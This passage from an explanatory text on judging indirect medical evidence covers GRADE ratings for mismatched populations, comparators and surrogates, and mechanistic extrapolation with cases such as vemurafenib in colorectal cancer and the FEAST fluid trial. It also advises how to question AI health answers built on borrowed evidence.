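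The reviewers therefore turned to five randomised trials that compared warfarin, a common anticlotting drug, with a placebo in other groups of patients. Bleeding was 2.99 times as frequent with warfarin (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). Even after the reviewers lowered its rating for the difference in population, this indirect evidence was more trustworthy than the direct evidence, and it gave them moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

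Suppose that 3 in 100 dialysis patients with a tissue valve bleed each year (an invented figure). Applying the ratio gives about 9 in 100 with a mechanical valve, with an interval from 4 to 18. It is fairly certain that a mechanical valve raises the risk of bleeding, but unclear by how much.

The comparison was mismatched too, because the trials tested a drug against a placebo, while the patient is choosing between two valves. The reviewers' inference depends on the drug accounting for most of the difference in bleeding. This is plausible because long-term anticlotting treatment is the main thing one group needs and the other does not. A rater who doubted this could reasonably have lowered the certainty again.

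### Covid antibodies after omicron

Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that two antibody treatments, sotrovimab and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The antibodies work by attaching to the virus's spike protein. The spike had changed in the omicron variants, and the antibodies neutralised those variants much less well in laboratory tests.

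Nobody had tested the antibodies in patients with the new variants. The guideline panel nevertheless concluded that the original trials had become very indirect evidence and that the antibodies were very unlikely to work, and it strongly recommended against them.

A rater who compared only the patients' ages and illnesses could have missed this mismatch, because the important change was in the virus. AI answers based on older documents carry a similar risk. A search that returned the 2021 trials would have found genuine randomised evidence and an official recommendation in favour, but both were out of date.

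### When the direction of the error is known

A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly chose which of more than 84,000 people to invite for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The risk of bowel cancer was 18% lower (interval 7% to 30%) among those invited, a difference of about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. But many of those invited never had the examination. Attendance was 33% in Poland and highest in Norway, at just over 60%.

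The trial gives a health ministry direct evidence about the effect of a programme of invitations. It gives indirect evidence to a person deciding whether to have a colonoscopy, who wants to know the effect of the examination itself. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that people who attended would cut their risk by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000. This estimate fits the personal question better but is more open to bias, because people who accept an invitation may differ in other ways from people who ignore it. An AI answer that told a patient "colonoscopy lowers the risk by 18%" would present the effect of being invited as the effect of the examination.

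A conclusion can still hold despite a mismatch if we know the direction of the error, even if we don't know its size. In some kidney cancer trials, patients whose disease had worsened on an older drug, interferon-alfa, could switch to the newer drug sunitinib or similar ones. The newer drugs still came out ahead, and switching could only have made their benefit look smaller, so Guyatt and colleagues see no need to lower the certainty that they are better.

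A poor comparator usually makes a new treatment look too good. Eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs compared them with haloperidol, an older one, at a fixed 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose. This made haloperidol's side effects look worse than they would in ordinary use. Seven of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began enrolling patients into a control group after a published trial had shown another treatment to be better. Such evidence is indirect for a patient whose doctor would offer the better treatment.

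Sometimes the only available evidence uses a poor comparator. Reviewers wanted to know how burosumab, a drug for an inherited phosphate disorder, compares with the usual phosphate and vitamin D treatment, but found only a trial against placebo. They treated its results as the most that burosumab could add to usual care and lowered the certainty of the evidence by one level. An AI could likewise describe such a figure as an upper limit.

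### Surrogates and rating down twice

Most two-level reductions for indirectness involve surrogate outcomes, which have often been misleading. People with kidney failure have disturbed calcium and phosphate levels, which may lead to fractures and heart attacks. The first studies of new treatments measured only calcium and phosphate. Guyatt and colleagues rate such results down two levels as evidence about fractures or heart attacks. They suggest that one level may be enough for bone density as a guide to fractures, or for calcium deposits in the coronary arteries as a guide to heart attacks, because these are probably better predictors. The number of levels depends on how likely a treatment that changes the surrogate is to change the outcome too.

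Indirectness can also combine with other faults. A review compared surgery with a catheter procedure for a narrowed mitral valve in the heart. Patients want to know whether their heart failure will get worse over the years, but no trial had measured long-term symptoms. Six trials with 458 patients had measured the area of the valve opening at 30 months, and the average difference between the two treatments was 0.13 cm² (interval −0.09 to 0.35). The reviewers reported little or no difference in symptoms "as inferred from" valve area, and rated the certainty very low because the evidence was indirect, imprecise and inconsistent. Their wording is a good model for an AI answer because it includes both the outcome that matters and the measurement behind the claim.

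### Why harms often carry over better than benefits

A drug's benefit depends on the disease it treats, but many of its side effects do not. Steroids raise blood sugar whether a doctor prescribes them for asthma or a skin disease, though their effect on the two diseases may be quite different. Guyatt and colleagues therefore advise lowering the rating of borrowed evidence about harms by one level at most. High-certainty evidence of harm in other conditions then remains high or moderate certainty in the new one. They consider it unwise to assume similar benefits.

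This is most useful for rare diseases, where trials are too small to measure side effects precisely. Guideline writers assessing steroids for thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare clotting disorder, have used data on steroids from other inflammatory conditions. Another team pooled steroid trials in sepsis, severe lung injury and pneumonia to estimate the side effects in all three more precisely. The warfarin evidence also carried over, because the drug impairs clotting whatever the patient is taking it for.

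Even when a side effect carries over, it may be more common in people who clear the drug slowly, take a higher dose or take it for longer, so a rater still has to compare clearance, dose and duration. If the harm carries over but the benefit does not, the balance of benefit and harm is worse for the target than for the source, and an AI answer that borrows both will make the treatment look better than it is.

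### The 2011 guidance and another system

The earlier *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) list four ways evidence can be indirect. According to the extract in *How to rate indirectness*, a help page for the guideline software MAGICapp, the first three are differences in population, intervention and outcome. For example, the population differs when oseltamivir trials in seasonal flu are used to judge the drug's value against bird flu. The fourth is a comparison of two treatments that have never been tested against each other, based on trials of each against a third. Core GRADE leaves out such comparisons, which now belong almost entirely to a separate kind of analysis, and makes mismatched comparators a category of their own.

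The older guidance already acknowledged how much it left to judgement. In one of its examples, a short course of relaxation training reduced disruptive behaviour at three months in people with learning disabilities, but the reviewers wanted to know the effect at nine months or more. The guidance says one could argue for lowering the rating by one level or two.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises American doctors on screening and other preventive care, handles part of the mismatch problem before rating. According to its *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, the researchers who review evidence for it include studies that are potentially relevant to American primary care, and the task force then weighs internal and external validity together. If its certainty about the net benefit is low, the result is "Insufficient", however large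 the benefit appears to be.

Core GRADE has no such cut-off, as the strong recommendation against covid antibodies shows. Guyatt and colleagues would rather base a decision on very low certainty evidence than on no evidence. The task force's rule protects healthy people from interventions that rest on distant evidence, which makes sense when doing nothing is safe. The rule is less helpful to a patient with a failing heart valve, who has to choose one valve or the other.

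### How well raters agree

Two people rating the same evidence often disagree about its indirectness, and how much they disagree depends on which aspect of indirectness they are judging. Meader and colleagues had pairs of reviewers independently apply a checklist to 29 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials). They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 1 for whether the outcome was a surrogate and 0.47 for whether the follow-up was long enough. It was below zero both for whether the study population applied to the target population and for whether the intervention did.

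Those last two results may look worse than they are. When nearly every item gets the same answer, kappa can fall below zero even if raters agree on most items. Six of the seven reviewers also had no formal GRADE training. Meader and colleagues suggest that the target population and intervention may not have been clear enough, and the reviewers could not discuss them. That supports writing down the target PICO in detail first.

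The overall rating for indirectness was more consistent. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, fed the checklist answers into a statistical model that gives each one a fixed weight. Kappa for indirectness rose to 0.69 (interval 0.44 to 0.94) because the model gave surrogates the most weight, so disagreements about populations hardly affected the result. This is little reassurance for borrowed advice, where the population is often in dispute.

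*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) found equally uneven results with experienced reviewers. Pairs of raters agreed on directness in every case for two reviews, one of shoulder surgery and one of pain relief after hip fracture, but in only 41% of cases for a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants. The raters considered only surrogate outcomes and missing head-to-head comparisons. They left out whether the patients matched because published guidance conflicted on whether that belonged in the rating.

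All three studies predate Core GRADE, so they don't show how well raters agree when they follow its advice. But they suggest that a rating of a population mismatch by one person or one AI system needs a second opinion.

### The objection that there is no formula

GRADE has no formula for how many levels to lower a rating for a given mismatch, so two careful raters can reach different ratings and neither can prove the other wrong. Meader and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist doesn't solve this, because it organises the information but doesn't show how much of it justifies a given reduction.

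Rating in whole levels also loses information. Llewellyn and colleagues compared their model with an experienced GRADE rater on 15 reviews, and the model gave the lower rating in nearly all the disagreements about overall certainty. This was partly because the rater tended to disregard any problem too small to lower the rating by a level, while the model added the small problems together. A study with slightly older patients, a slightly lower dose and slightly shorter follow-up might keep a high rating under the usual method, although the three differences together could matter.

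One alternative is to model the mismatch, for example by assuming how many heart attacks a given fall in cholesterol prevents and calculating the result. Guyatt and colleagues considered this for surrogates but left it out of Core GRADE because they expected it to add little rigour. Their objection is reasonable, since the result depends on an assumption that is usually what is in doubt. But a model produces a figure, which later evidence can contradict much more easily than a rating of "moderate". AURORA, for example, contradicted the benefit implied by its patients' fall in LDL cholesterol.

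GRADE's developers have since moved towards more explicit rules. *A decision algorithm for assessing indirectness in core GRADE* (Guyatt, Eachempati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this step. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that applies decision rules to each part of the rating under human oversight. Its developers were still testing a first version when the paper was written. Fixed rules should make ratings more repeatable, but if a rule is mistaken, raters who follow it will agree on the wrong rating.

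Software also can't define the question. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) lists what people still have to specify when AI helps with a rating, starting with the PICO (population, intervention, comparator and outcome), and expects them to check the AI's reasons for its main decisions. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot to rate its own evidence can let it fill in the columns, but has to supply the target and confirm what the study did.

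### Rating one AI answer

Suppose a man who vapes asks a chatbot whether nortriptyline, an antidepressant that doctors sometimes prescribe to people giving up smoking, would help him stop vaping. He plans to use nicotine patches as well. The chatbot replies that the drug is unlikely to help, because in a trial of 901 people 11% of those taking it quit, against 9% on placebo. He then searches for trials of the drug in people who vape and finds none. The trial the chatbot cited is real, and the figures are correct.

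The table rates the answer on the assumption that the trial was well run. The switch from smoking to vaping affects both the population and the outcome, but it is one difference, so it lowers the rating by only one level. The last fault, imprecision, is not a mismatch, but it counts toward the overall rating. Reviewers who combined this trial with others rated the evidence on nortriptyline for smokers as low certainty because of indirectness and imprecision, so a rating one level lower for people who vape is reasonable. Very low certainty does not mean that the drug fails, so the chatbot should have told him that nobody knows whether it helps people stop vaping.

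| Part of the question | What the man wants to know | The trial as carried out | Is the effect likely to differ substantially? | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | An adult who vapes | Adults attending a stop-smoking service | Quite possibly, since the habits differ even though both involve nicotine | 1 |
| Intervention | Nortriptyline taken as prescribed, with nicotine patches | Nortriptyline with nicotine replacement, but only 59% were still taking the drug after four weeks | Probably, since full use might have shown a larger benefit | 1 |
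| Comparator | Nicotine patches alone | Placebo with nicotine replacement | Unlikely | 0 |
| Outcome | Not vaping after a year | Not smoking a year after the quit date | Already counted under population | 0 |
| Imprecision | A clear yes or no | Risk ratio for quitting 1.26 (interval 0.84 to 1.87) | Not a mismatch, but the data allow anything from 16% fewer quitters to 87% more | 1 |
| **Certainty** | | | | **High to very low** |

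## Checking whether the same mechanism operates in the target

To rate a mismatch, people have to judge whether a treatment's effect is likely to differ in the target. They usually do this by thinking about the treatment's *mechanism*, the steps that lead from it to the outcome. AI advice is often based on mechanism too. For example, a chatbot might predict that a drug should help a patient because it blocks a protein involved in the patient's disease. This conclusion follows only if the later steps also work the same way in the target as in the source, and researchers have often checked only the first few.

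### Why counting similarities is not enough

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and some have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form of such arguments. The source and target share some known features, and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has it as well. John Stuart Mill thought that each resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, unless we know the resemblance is irrelevant. An AI search that ranks studies by how closely they match a query relies on resemblance in much the same way.

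A similarity can also count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet ancient Mars is more likely to have supported life, because cold makes life harder to sustain.

A single relevant similarity can be stronger evidence than a long list of less relevant ones. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S. He had seen only morphine cause this, so he guessed that meperidine would relieve pain too, and later tests in animals and people confirmed that it did.

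In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard, which required a causal connection, within the source, between the features it shares with the target and the feature someone wants to infer. Reid's argument fails this test because he had no evidence that having a moon or turning on an axis helps a planet support life. Hesse also rejected an analogy if the target lacked something essential to how the source works. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, for example, but heat does not keep a constant total quantity as a flowing fluid does.

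Her causal requirement is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods, but his prediction was reasonable because the properties occurred together so consistently. He also proposed an experiment to check it.

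Paul Bartha's version, published in 2010, allows for such cases. He asks people to state the connection in the source explicitly, whether it is a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof, and then look for a critical difference, something the connection depends on that the target lacks. In one of his examples, the source is the fact that of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. One might guess from this that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, a mathematician would list the assumptions in the proof about rectangles and check whether each has a counterpart in three dimensions. Other differences between rectangles and boxes do not matter, however many there are.

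Coronary disease causes a small share of deaths among dialysis patients, which would have counted as a critical difference for statins under Bartha's test. A patient's nationality would not count as one unless it affected how cholesterol leads to heart attacks.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can establish whether an analogy is sound, because each analogy is justified by facts about its own subject. He has a point, since Bartha's test cannot identify the critical differences in kidney disease for someone who knows nothing about kidneys, though it does show that person what to ask a specialist.

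### Comparing only the stages likely to differ

Checking every step of a mechanism in the target would lead back to the extrapolator's circle. Steel instead proposes *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, step by step. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage, close to the outcome.

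Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould that grows on spoiled food. It causes liver cancer in rats but is much less dangerous to mice. People exposed to it also had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether people process the poison as rats do or as mice do.

The body first converts aflatoxin into a reactive substance. Mice, rats and humans all do this in a similar way, but mice do it fastest, so someone comparing only this step would have expected mice to be at the greatest risk. However, mice then neutralise the substance very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the substance goes on to bind to DNA and cause a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans.

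A late stage is the most informative one to check because an earlier difference matters only if it changes what happens later. If aflatoxin damages DNA in human cells as it does in rats, no earlier difference has prevented that damage. This reasoning requires that every route from the cause to the outcome passes through that stage, which Steel calls a *bottleneck*, and that the stage leads to the outcome in the target too. The second requirement was the doubtful one for statins in dialysis patients.

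The method can support the claim that a treatment has some effect in the target, but it cannot give the size of the effect. Khosrowi also points out that it is better at explaining effects that have already occurred than at predicting new ones. Aflatoxin researchers could study people who had already eaten the poison, but when nobody in the target has received a treatment, there are no records of how it affects the later stages of the chain. Researchers can sometimes test part of the chain, for instance by trying an insecticide on mosquitoes from the target area before anyone hands out treated bed nets. Someone who asks an AI whether to start a treatment is asking for a prediction, so evidence about the later stages will often be missing.

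### Objections and replies

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) makes four objections to this use of mechanisms. The most serious is that people rarely know the whole mechanism. A researcher who has found what looks like a bottleneck cannot rule out other effects of the treatment that bypass it.

Another objection is that mechanisms found in the laboratory may not operate in patients. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. Yet when researchers gave it to people, the levels of certain steroid hormones did not fall, presumably because the body compensated.

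Mechanisms can also have paradoxical effects. Some epilepsy drugs can cause seizures, and antidepressants can make depression worse. So a shared mechanism does not guarantee that two groups will respond in the same way. Some undiscovered factor might explain each paradox, but a doctor who has to decide before it is discovered can't use it.

Their last objection is that Steel does not escape the circle. To show that humans process aflatoxin as rats do, researchers had to study human metabolism, and Howick and colleagues argue that this made the rat studies redundant. This objection is weaker than the others because the metabolic studies showed what human cells do with the poison, not that people get cancer from it. The rat experiments supplied the link to cancer.

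Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, defend how the International Agency for Research on Cancer extrapolates from mechanisms when it classifies carcinogens. They appeal to *robustness analysis*, or checking whether a result holds across several methods or models. If rats, human cells and bacteria all show the same DNA damage, the damage is unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of any one of them. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* answers the charge that mechanistic reasoning is unreliable. Defenders of such reasoning generally argue for combining it with clinical studies, which is a more modest claim than the one Howick and colleagues attack.

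Howick and colleagues agree with the other side that mechanisms can justify caution. Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected the danger. Mechanisms are usually a better reason to doubt borrowed advice than to trust it, because one known difference at a necessary step is enough to cast doubt on an extrapolation, while a known similarity leaves all the other steps unchecked.

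### Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack

A well-known failure of mechanistic reasoning in medicine involved a surrogate outcome. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this against a placebo. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so they had confirmed the first link for everyone they compared. They stopped the two drugs, encainide and flecainide, after about ten months. By then, according to Howick and colleagues, 4.5% of patients on the drugs had died of an arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo. The death rate from all causes was 4.7 percentage points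 higher on the drugs, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

These drugs would have passed a check at the last known stage, because they did reduce extra beats. But they also harmed the heart in a way that did not involve that stage. Nobody could have predicted the death rate, but there were two reasons for doubt before the trial. Extra beats had only been shown to correlate with death, and a damaged heart could cause both. Doctors also knew that antiarrhythmic drugs sometimes cause arrhythmias.

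### Vemurafenib in melanoma and colorectal cancer

About half of all skin melanomas have a mutation at a position called V600 in the BRAF gene. The usual form, V600E, leaves a protein that promotes growth permanently switched on. Vemurafenib blocks the mutated protein. *Advances in Personalized Targeted Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma and Non-Invasive Tumor Monitoring* describes a trial of 675 people with advanced melanoma and this mutation, in which 48% of those on vemurafenib responded, compared with 5% of those on chemotherapy. (A response normally means that the combined diameter of the measured tumours has shrunk by at least 30%.)

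Between 5% and 15% of colorectal cancers have BRAF mutations too, and these cancers are hard to treat. Vemurafenib had also stopped the growth of colorectal cancer cells with the mutation in the laboratory, so there was good reason to try it in patients. Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015) gave it to 21 patients in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*. One responded (5%, 95% confidence interval 1% to 24%), and the disease typically worsened after about two months. If half of such tumours responded, as in melanoma, the chance of at most one response in 21 patients would be about 1 in 95,000.

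The same argument worked for lung cancer. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015) ran a *basket trial*, which tests one drug on several cancers that share a mutation. Vemurafenib alone produced no responses in ten colorectal patients, but eight of 19 lung cancer patients (42%) responded. *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports a 37% response rate after the investigators enlarged the lung group to 62. The shared mutation was a good reason to test the drug in other cancers, but it was not enough to predict which of them would respond.

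Researchers then looked for the stage at which colorectal cancer differed from melanoma. Kopetz and colleagues found that colorectal cancer patients had about as much vemurafenib in their blood as melanoma patients, so the drug was being absorbed normally. Colorectal cancer cells have more of a protein that pumps vemurafenib out, but this probably didn't explain the difference, because dabrafenib, a BRAF blocker that the pump does not remove, had also done poorly.

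The difference appeared further down the signaling chain. In healthy cells, a surface receptor called EGFR detects growth signals and activates a protein called RAS. RAS activates BRAF and related proteins, which activate MEK, which activates ERK, and ERK makes the cell grow and divide. *BRAF Mutation in Colorectal Cancers* explains that high ERK activity also reduces EGFR activity, which limits further signaling. Mutated BRAF needs no signal from EGFR or RAS, so it keeps ERK active while EGFR activity stays low.

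When vemurafenib blocks the mutated BRAF, ERK activity falls and no longer restrains EGFR. EGFR then activates RAS, which causes BRAF and related proteins to form pairs that the drug blocks poorly, and ERK becomes active again. This rebound is stronger in colorectal cancer than in melanoma. Corcoran, in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium*, reported that BRAF blockers fully suppressed the pathway in melanoma but only briefly in colorectal cancer, where the cells had more EGFR. Both cancers have the same pathway, so checking only for its presence would have missed the difference in how strongly one part of it responded to the drug.

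In *Combined BRAF and MEK Inhibition With Dabrafenib and Trametinib*, Corcoran, Atreya and colleagues (2015) made something close to the late-stage comparison that Steel recommends. They gave 43 patients with colorectal cancer dabrafenib and trametinib, which blocks MEK, and took tumour samples from some of them before and during treatment. In the nine patients with usable samples, the active form of ERK fell by an average of 47%, less than the 75% fall seen in melanoma with dabrafenib alone. Five of the 43 patients (12%) responded.

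The EGFR explanation did not fit all the early evidence. Neither Kopetz and colleagues nor Corcoran and colleagues found that the amount of EGFR in a tumour predicted how the patient would do. When Hyman and colleagues gave vemurafenib with cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR, only one of 26 assessed patients responded, although about half had some shrinkage. That may have been a harsh test, because 12 of the 27 patients had already received an EGFR antibody. At that point a sceptic could reasonably have said that little evidence from patients supported the EGFR feedback explanation.

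Randomised trials then supported the explanation. *Update in Systemic and Targeted Therapies in Gastrointestinal Oncology* describes a trial of 106 patients in which adding vemurafenib to cetuximab and the chemotherapy drug irinotecan improved tumour response. The BEACON trial, published in 2019, enrolled 665 people whose BRAF-mutated colorectal cancer had worsened after earlier treatment. Of those given cetuximab with encorafenib, another BRAF blocker, 20% responded, compared with 2% of those given cetuximab with chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.4 months in the encorafenib group and 5.4 months in the chemotherapy group.

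This was a success for mechanistic reasoning, but a limited one, since most patients still did not respond and the gain in survival was three months. The laboratory evidence was also an imperfect guide to which combination to use. According to *Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies*, preclinical studies had favoured blocking BRAF and MEK over blocking BRAF and EGFR. In patients, 12% responded to the first combination and 20% to the second, although these figures come from separate trials and can't be fairly compared.

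*BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* (Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies with 3,141 patients, half of whom had colorectal cancer. It reports response rates in colorectal cancer of 5% to 20% for BRAF blockers alone and 45% to 51% for combinations. The 45% to 51% range cannot apply to every combination, because the response rate in the BEACON trial was well below it. Only three of the studies were randomised.

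In 2022 American regulators approved dabrafenib with trametinib for advanced solid tumours with the V600E mutation, wherever in the body the cancer began, if patients had no satisfactory alternative. The approval excludes colorectal cancer because it is known to resist BRAF blockers. An AI that described the drugs as approved for any solid tumour with the mutation would be almost right, but it would mislead patients with colorectal cancer.

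Before the trial of vemurafenib alone, a careful person could have known that EGFR matters in colorectal cancer, because doctors already treated the disease with EGFR antibodies. That was a reason to check the late stages of the pathway during treatment, but it was not enough to predict a response rate of 5%, particularly when the cell experiments looked promising. Corcoran and colleagues describe the drug's failure as predicted by preclinical studies, but Kopetz and colleagues note that the most compelling work on EGFR feedback appeared after they had first reported their own results.

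### Imatinib from leukaemia to a gut tumour

Chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a solid tumour of the gut wall, look much less alike than two solid tumours with the same mutation, yet imatinib works for both. It treats the leukaemia by blocking BCR-ABL, the abnormal enzyme the cancer depends on. Laboratory tests showed that imatinib also blocks a related enzyme, KIT. In 1998 Japanese researchers reported that many gastrointestinal stromal tumours have mutations that leave KIT permanently switched on.

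In the source domain, blocking an overactive enzyme stops a cancer that depends on it. To extend this to the gut tumour, researchers needed evidence that the tumour depended on the enzyme KIT and that imatinib reached and blocked KIT's mutated form. Cell experiments supported both, and the first patient treated improved markedly. Conventional chemotherapy had rarely worked against this tumour, but *Efficacy and safety of imatinib mesylate in advanced gastrointestinal stromal tumors* (Demetri et al., 2002) reported that 54% of 147 patients had a partial response to imatinib.

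Later analysis of the tumours supported the mechanism. About 84% of patients with the most common kind of KIT mutation responded, compared with about half of those with another kind and none of those without a detectable mutation in KIT or a closely related gene. If imatinib worked in some other way, its success should not have depended so closely on the mutation.

Before the trials, the case for imatinib in gastrointestinal stromal tumours was not obviously stronger than the case for vemurafenib in colorectal cancer. Each drug blocked a protein that a mutation had switched on, and each had worked on cancer cells in the laboratory. Small trials in patients soon showed that imatinib worked far better. A plausible mechanism with some laboratory support is therefore a good reason to run a small trial, but a much weaker reason to treat patients outside a trial.

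### What to ask an AI that argues from mechanism

A language model can fluently explain vemurafenib's failure because the papers it was trained on contain the explanation. Its account of an untested treatment may sound just as convincing, even if it leaves out a step that no trial has yet revealed. So it is best to ask first whether anyone has tried the treatment in the target group, and what happened. A trial in which one of 21 patients responded should outweigh any argument based on a shared mutation.

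If there is no such trial, the person can ask the model to list each step from the treatment to the outcome they care about, and to say whether the evidence for each step comes from target patients, their cells, animals or only the source. For vemurafenib in colorectal cancer before the trials, the list would have shown that the target patients had the mutation and that the drug worked on their kind of cancer in the laboratory, but it would have contained no evidence about ERK in treated patients. For flecainide, it would have shown strong evidence that the drug reduced extra beats, but only a correlation between extra beats and death.

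The next step is to ask where the target is most likely to differ, and whether anyone has measured the latest stage at which that difference would show. A useful answer is specific enough to check, such as "this tumour has more EGFR, which could reactivate the pathway", rather than a general remark that biology is complex.

Asking what else the treatment does is also worthwhile, because patients in CAST died from an effect outside the intended chain. For an older patient, this includes asking which organ clears the drug and whether that organ still works well.

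Finally, the reader can start a new conversation and ask the model to explain why the treatment would fail in the target. If it gives an equally detailed mechanism for failure, the first explanation is weak evidence that the treatment will work. The two explanations may still differ on something measurable, such as whether ERK stays suppressed during treatment, and a specialist may know whether anyone has measured it.

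## Checking whether the target setting provides what the treatment needs

A treatment can act on the body the same way in two places and still help patients in only one. The hospitals in a trial may have had staff, machines or tests that another hospital lacks, and readers of the published result often can't tell how much it depended on them.

### Support factors

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie argue that a treatment never produces an outcome alone. It also needs other conditions, which they call *support factors*. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen. Homework raises marks only if pupils have somewhere to study and teachers who comment on their work. A trial can show that a treatment worked in a setting where enough people had the support factors. Someone who wants to use it elsewhere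 has to find out what those factors were and whether the new setting has them.

A support factor is an effect modifier that belongs to the setting. If p is the share of patients who have it, then:

average effect = p × (effect with the factor) + (1 − p) × (effect without it)

Suppose a treatment saves 10 lives per 100 patients who can also get oxygen, and causes 2 extra deaths per 100 who can't (invented figures). In a trial where 90% of patients can get oxygen, it saves a net 8.8 lives per 100. In a district where 20% can, it saves a net 0.4, and where nobody can, it causes 2 extra deaths. The investigators would see only the 8.8. Randomisation gives both arms of the trial the same access to oxygen, which makes the comparison fair but also keeps it from showing that oxygen mattered.

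### A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Cartwright and Hardie's main example is a child-nutrition programme. According to IntraHealth, a health organisation, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu ran it with the World Bank in 318 rural administrative blocks. Workers weighed young children, gave extra food to those who were growing poorly and taught their mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition declined. Bangladesh then ran a similar programme, from 1996 to 2002 according to ENN, a nutrition network. World Bank evaluators found little improvement that they could attribute to it.

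Cartwright and Hardie's explanation is that the Bangladeshi programme taught people who could not use the lessons. In many rural households, men bought the food and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so a young mother had little power to change her child's meals. Some families also shared the child's extra food with others or gave it to the child in place of a meal. The support factor in Tamil Nadu was mothers' greater control over food.

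The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The government did not choose areas at random, and evaluators who used different comparison areas disagreed about how much the programme had achieved. ENN reports that Bangladesh continued the same activities under another name until 2011. A later programme set out to involve husbands and mothers-in-law, and its researchers reported that the programme worked. But according to a summary by The Communication Initiative, the researchers credited the whole package, including good service and wide coverage, so nobody knows whether involving the relatives made the difference.

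### Fluids for African children in shock

Shock is a dangerous failure of the circulation. In well-equipped hospitals, doctors treat it with a *bolus*, a large volume of fluid run quickly into a vein. The FEAST trial, described in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013), tested this treatment in six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda that had no intensive care. The main part of the trial enrolled 3,141 feverish children aged 60 days to 12 years. All had at least one sign of poor circulation and were either losing consciousness or struggling to breathe. The investigators randomly assigned them to a bolus of albumin (a blood protein in solution), a bolus of salt water, or fluid given slowly without a bolus.

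The review *Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings* describes a trial in which 111 of 1,050 children given a bolus of albumin died within 48 hours (10.6%), as did 110 of 1,047 given a bolus of saline (10.5%) and 76 of 1,044 given no bolus (7.3%). The risk ratio for death with any bolus compared with none was 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.86), or about one extra death for every 31 children given a bolus. The trial's monitoring committee stopped it early.

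Most of the excess deaths among children given a fluid bolus came from collapse of the circulation, which killed 4.6% of them and 2.6% of the other children. Reviewers classified the deaths without knowing which treatment each child had received. Maitland and colleagues had expected the extra fluid to flood the lungs or make the brain swell, but deaths from breathing failure differed less (2.2% and 1.3%), and deaths from brain complications hardly differed. Signs of shock disappeared within the first hour in 43% of children given a bolus and 32% of the others, as doctors would expect. Yet the excess deaths occurred both in children who had improved by then and in those who had not.

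One of the investigators' suggestions involves a support factor. Rapid fluid may restore circulation but strain the heart and blood vessels, so that a child then needs drugs to support them and perhaps a ventilator, both of which an intensive care unit can provide. The investigators also suggested that the fluid disturbed the blood's acidity, or that shock protects a sick child and reversing it suddenly does damage. If either is right, boluses could be harmful in rich hospitals too.

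Critics questioned whether these were the right children. According to the review *Fluid Bolus Therapy in Pediatric Sepsis*, around 70% did not meet the World Health Organization's strict definition of shock. This objection is weak because the harm was at least as clear in the sickest children. Among those who had severe shock or acidic blood but no breathing or neurological syndrome, 10% died with a bolus and 3% died without one.

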